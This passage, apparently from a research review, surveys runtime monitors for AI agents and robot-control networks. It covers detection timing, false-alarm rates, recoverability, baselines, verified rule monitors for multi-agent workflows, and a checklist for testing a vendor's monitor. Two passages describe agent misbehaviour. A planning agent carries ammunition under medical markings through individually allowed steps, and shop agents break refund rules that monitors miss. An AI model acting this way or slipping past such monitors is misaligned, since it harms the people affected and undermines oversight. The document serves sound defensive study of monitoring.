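| TerminalBench (command line) | 3 steps | 9.5% | 96.4% | 22.4% |
| TerminalBench | unlimited | 10.9% | 87.9% | 62.3% |

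On average across all the horizons tried, the monitor caught between 56.1% and 93.0% of failures, depending on the benchmark. With a longer horizon, it gave earlier warnings but sometimes missed more failures.

Detection rates can mislead when reported without the time of the alarm. An older statistical method caught every failed run on three of the benchmarks, but with only 4% to 8% of the run left. PrefixGuard also did much better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which judged a sample of partial logs without training for the task.

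On τ²-Bench, the false-alarm rate was above 10% at every horizon. This does not contradict the calculation, which gives an average over all the sets of 718 runs the researchers might have drawn. They used the same set for every horizon, so one unrepresentative set could explain all the excess.

A more serious limitation is that every task in the test also appeared in the training data, although the runs were different. The monitor may have learned which tasks agents usually fail, which would not help it on a new task. Huang and colleagues did not measure how well it works on new tasks or new agents.

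### The same threshold on new tasks

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) found in *RESCUE* that monitors can far exceed their false-alarm limit when the tasks change. They tested monitors on π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, two neural networks that control a simulated robot arm. They set each monitor's threshold to give 5% false alarms on one group of runs, then measured the false-alarm rate on another.

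One monitor, a probe on OpenVLA-OFT's activations, raised false alarms on an average of 26.5% of successful runs when the tasks were missing from its training data. It still usually scored failed runs higher than successful ones, but the scores had shifted, so the old threshold no longer fitted them.

A simpler monitor measured the time since the robot's hand last moved more than a centimetre. Its false-alarm rate was about 7% with both networks. Another monitor drew eight possible actions from π0.5 at each decision and measured how much they differed. Its false-alarm rate was 2.3%. These two monitors had an easier test than the probe because their test runs came from familiar tasks.

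A rate below the target can also be a problem. It suggests that the threshold is higher than the designer intended, so the monitor may miss failures it could have caught.

### Is there still time to act?

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also measured whether a run could still be saved when the alarm went off. They stored the complete state of the simulation every few steps, restarted it from these points and recorded how often the robot succeeded. A point counted as recoverable if the chance of success was at least 50% by a cautious estimate.

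Whether an alarm comes in time depends on what the robot does after it. On the harder set of tasks, 66 of OpenVLA-OFT's runs failed. If the robot carried on as before, only 14 of these runs had any recoverable point, and the last such point came at a median of step 44 out of 220. With a scripted recovery, in which the robot paused, let go of anything it was holding and moved its hand back before continuing, 33 runs had a recoverable point, and the median for the last one moved to step 64. The same script reduced the number of recoverable runs in tests of OpenVLA-OFT on easier tasks with added disturbances.

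When the robot carried on without the script, every monitor raised its alarm too late in more than half of the failures that had once been recoverable. Late alarms alone don't show that a monitor is badly timed. For OpenVLA-OFT, the chance to recover ended so early that an alarm at a random moment would also have been too late in about 73% of these failures.

An operator could still save time by stopping a hopeless run and starting again. The monitor that watched for movement caught 88% of OpenVLA-OFT's failures, at step 133 on average, and stopping there saved 87 steps. The researchers assumed that one robot reset was equivalent to ten typical successful runs, so the saving was worth about 0.09 resets. A false alarm wasted the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, mainly through the reset and the new attempt, which cancelled out the savings from about 14 true alarms.

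Since 14% of runs failed, the monitor would have been worth using only if its false-alarm rate were below 1.01%. Its actual rate was 7.25%, which made it worse than having no monitor. Even a monitor that caught every failure at the first step would have needed a false-alarm rate of about 3% or less to be worth using.

These limits depend on how often the robot fails and how serious a failure is. The probe did reduce overall losses in three of six tests where failures were more common. In the simulation, a failed run wasted time but broke nothing. If failures could injure someone or damage equipment, an operator could reasonably accept many more false alarms.

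### When a clock works as well as a monitor

All 262 failures in the robot experiments were timeouts: the simulator stopped the robot because it had not finished by step 220. A program that only counted steps could therefore separate failed runs from successful ones perfectly (AUROC 1.000), but its score became decisive only when the run was over.

Run length affects the other monitors' scores too. The movement monitor had an AUROC of 0.979 over whole runs, but only 0.637 when limited to the early part of each run. Much of its apparent accuracy came from the length of the failed runs.

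A rule that stopped every unfinished run at step 168 cost about the same as never stopping a run, and less than the movement monitor. The researchers then reversed the movement monitor so that it treated recent movement as a sign of failure. In all four settings, this deliberately wrong monitor cost less than random alarms at the same rate, so beating random alarms is weak evidence that a monitor works.

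### Monitors that check written rules

When a monitor checks a written rule instead of learning from past runs, engineers can prove that it applies the rule correctly. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) gives such a proof for groups of agents that send one another messages. In one example, an agent may merge a change into a program only if a testing agent has passed the version it is about to merge and a security agent has cleared that same version.

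Each agent runs its own part of the monitor. Every message carries a summary of the sender's information about the other agents, so the merging agent can check the rule without a central log. Bollig proved that the monitor's verdict always matches the meaning of the rule, and checked the proof with the software tool Lean. In the merging example, the monitor added less than a tenth of a millisecond per event.

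The proof covers the rule as written, which may not be exactly what the designer wants. Suppose the testing agent passes a change, then finds a bug and sends a second message. If the merging agent acts before this message arrives, the monitor allows it to merge the faulty change. This is correct under the rule, which refers only to what the merging agent could have known.

Monitors also need information from several steps to check some rules. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans medical evacuations. The agent requests protective medical markings for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, changes the cargo list and sends the aircraft across. Each action is allowed by itself, but the notes on the cargo list mention ammunition, which an aircraft with medical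 markings must not carry. To stop the last action, the monitor has to record the markings, track the aircraft's position and interpret the notes.

In simulations of three kinds of work, Kekatos and colleagues found that a monitor with all three abilities blocked every attack and raised no false alarms. Monitors with only one or two of them let a substantial share of attacks through. The result depends on the monitor seeing every relevant tool and receiving truthful data. A monitor that reads free text can also make mistakes that a proof about the rule does not cover.

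A rule monitor detects only violations of its rules. Huang and colleagues wrote five rules for the shop tasks in τ²-Bench, such as a requirement that refunds go to the original payment method or the customer's gift card. They used PrefixGuard's event types to build a small state machine and searched it for paths that broke a rule. A state machine can combine steps into runs that never happened, so they checked every violation against the original logs.

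| Result according to the benchmark | Runs | Runs that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 94 | 19 |
| Succeeded | 265 | 21 |

The rules missed 75 of the 94 failures, even though the researchers had written them after studying failed runs. The 21 violations flagged in successful runs were real, but they would count as false alarms under the benchmark's labels. The benchmark had counted those runs as successes because the task came out right in the end. In five of the 21, the shop's software had not rejected the forbidden action.

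### Testing the retailer's monitor

Suppose the retailer buys a monitor that reads its customer-service agent's logs and is supposed to detect a stale index. Before relying on it, the retailer could test it in this way:

1. *Change only the fault.* Engineers send the same questions to a test copy with a stale index and to a healthy copy. If the monitor fires equally often on both, it is not detecting the stale index.
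2. *Fix the threshold before the test.* The test should then include kinds of question that the supplier didn't use for training or for setting the threshold, such as questions about a new range of products.
3. *Use enough healthy runs.* If 25 independent healthy runs produce no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 11%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that it is below 0.1%, the retailer would need about 3,000 healthy runs without a false alarm.
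4. *Compare it with something trivial.* A script could raise an alarm on every conversation with more than ten messages. If it does as well as the monitor, the monitor may only be measuring length.
5. *Start the clock at the fault.* The retailer should not measure the delay from the first complaint. It should also count how many customers receive a wrong answer before staff can respond.
6. *Run the same logs twice.* If the monitor uses a language model, its verdicts may change.
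7. *Use the real failure rate.* The retailer can put its own estimate into the formula for true alarms, then decide whether its staff could check that many.

Engineers can stop the rebuild job as often as they like, so they can measure precisely how often the monitor detects this fault. The retailer could not infer from the result how often the monitor catches faults that nobody thought to inject.
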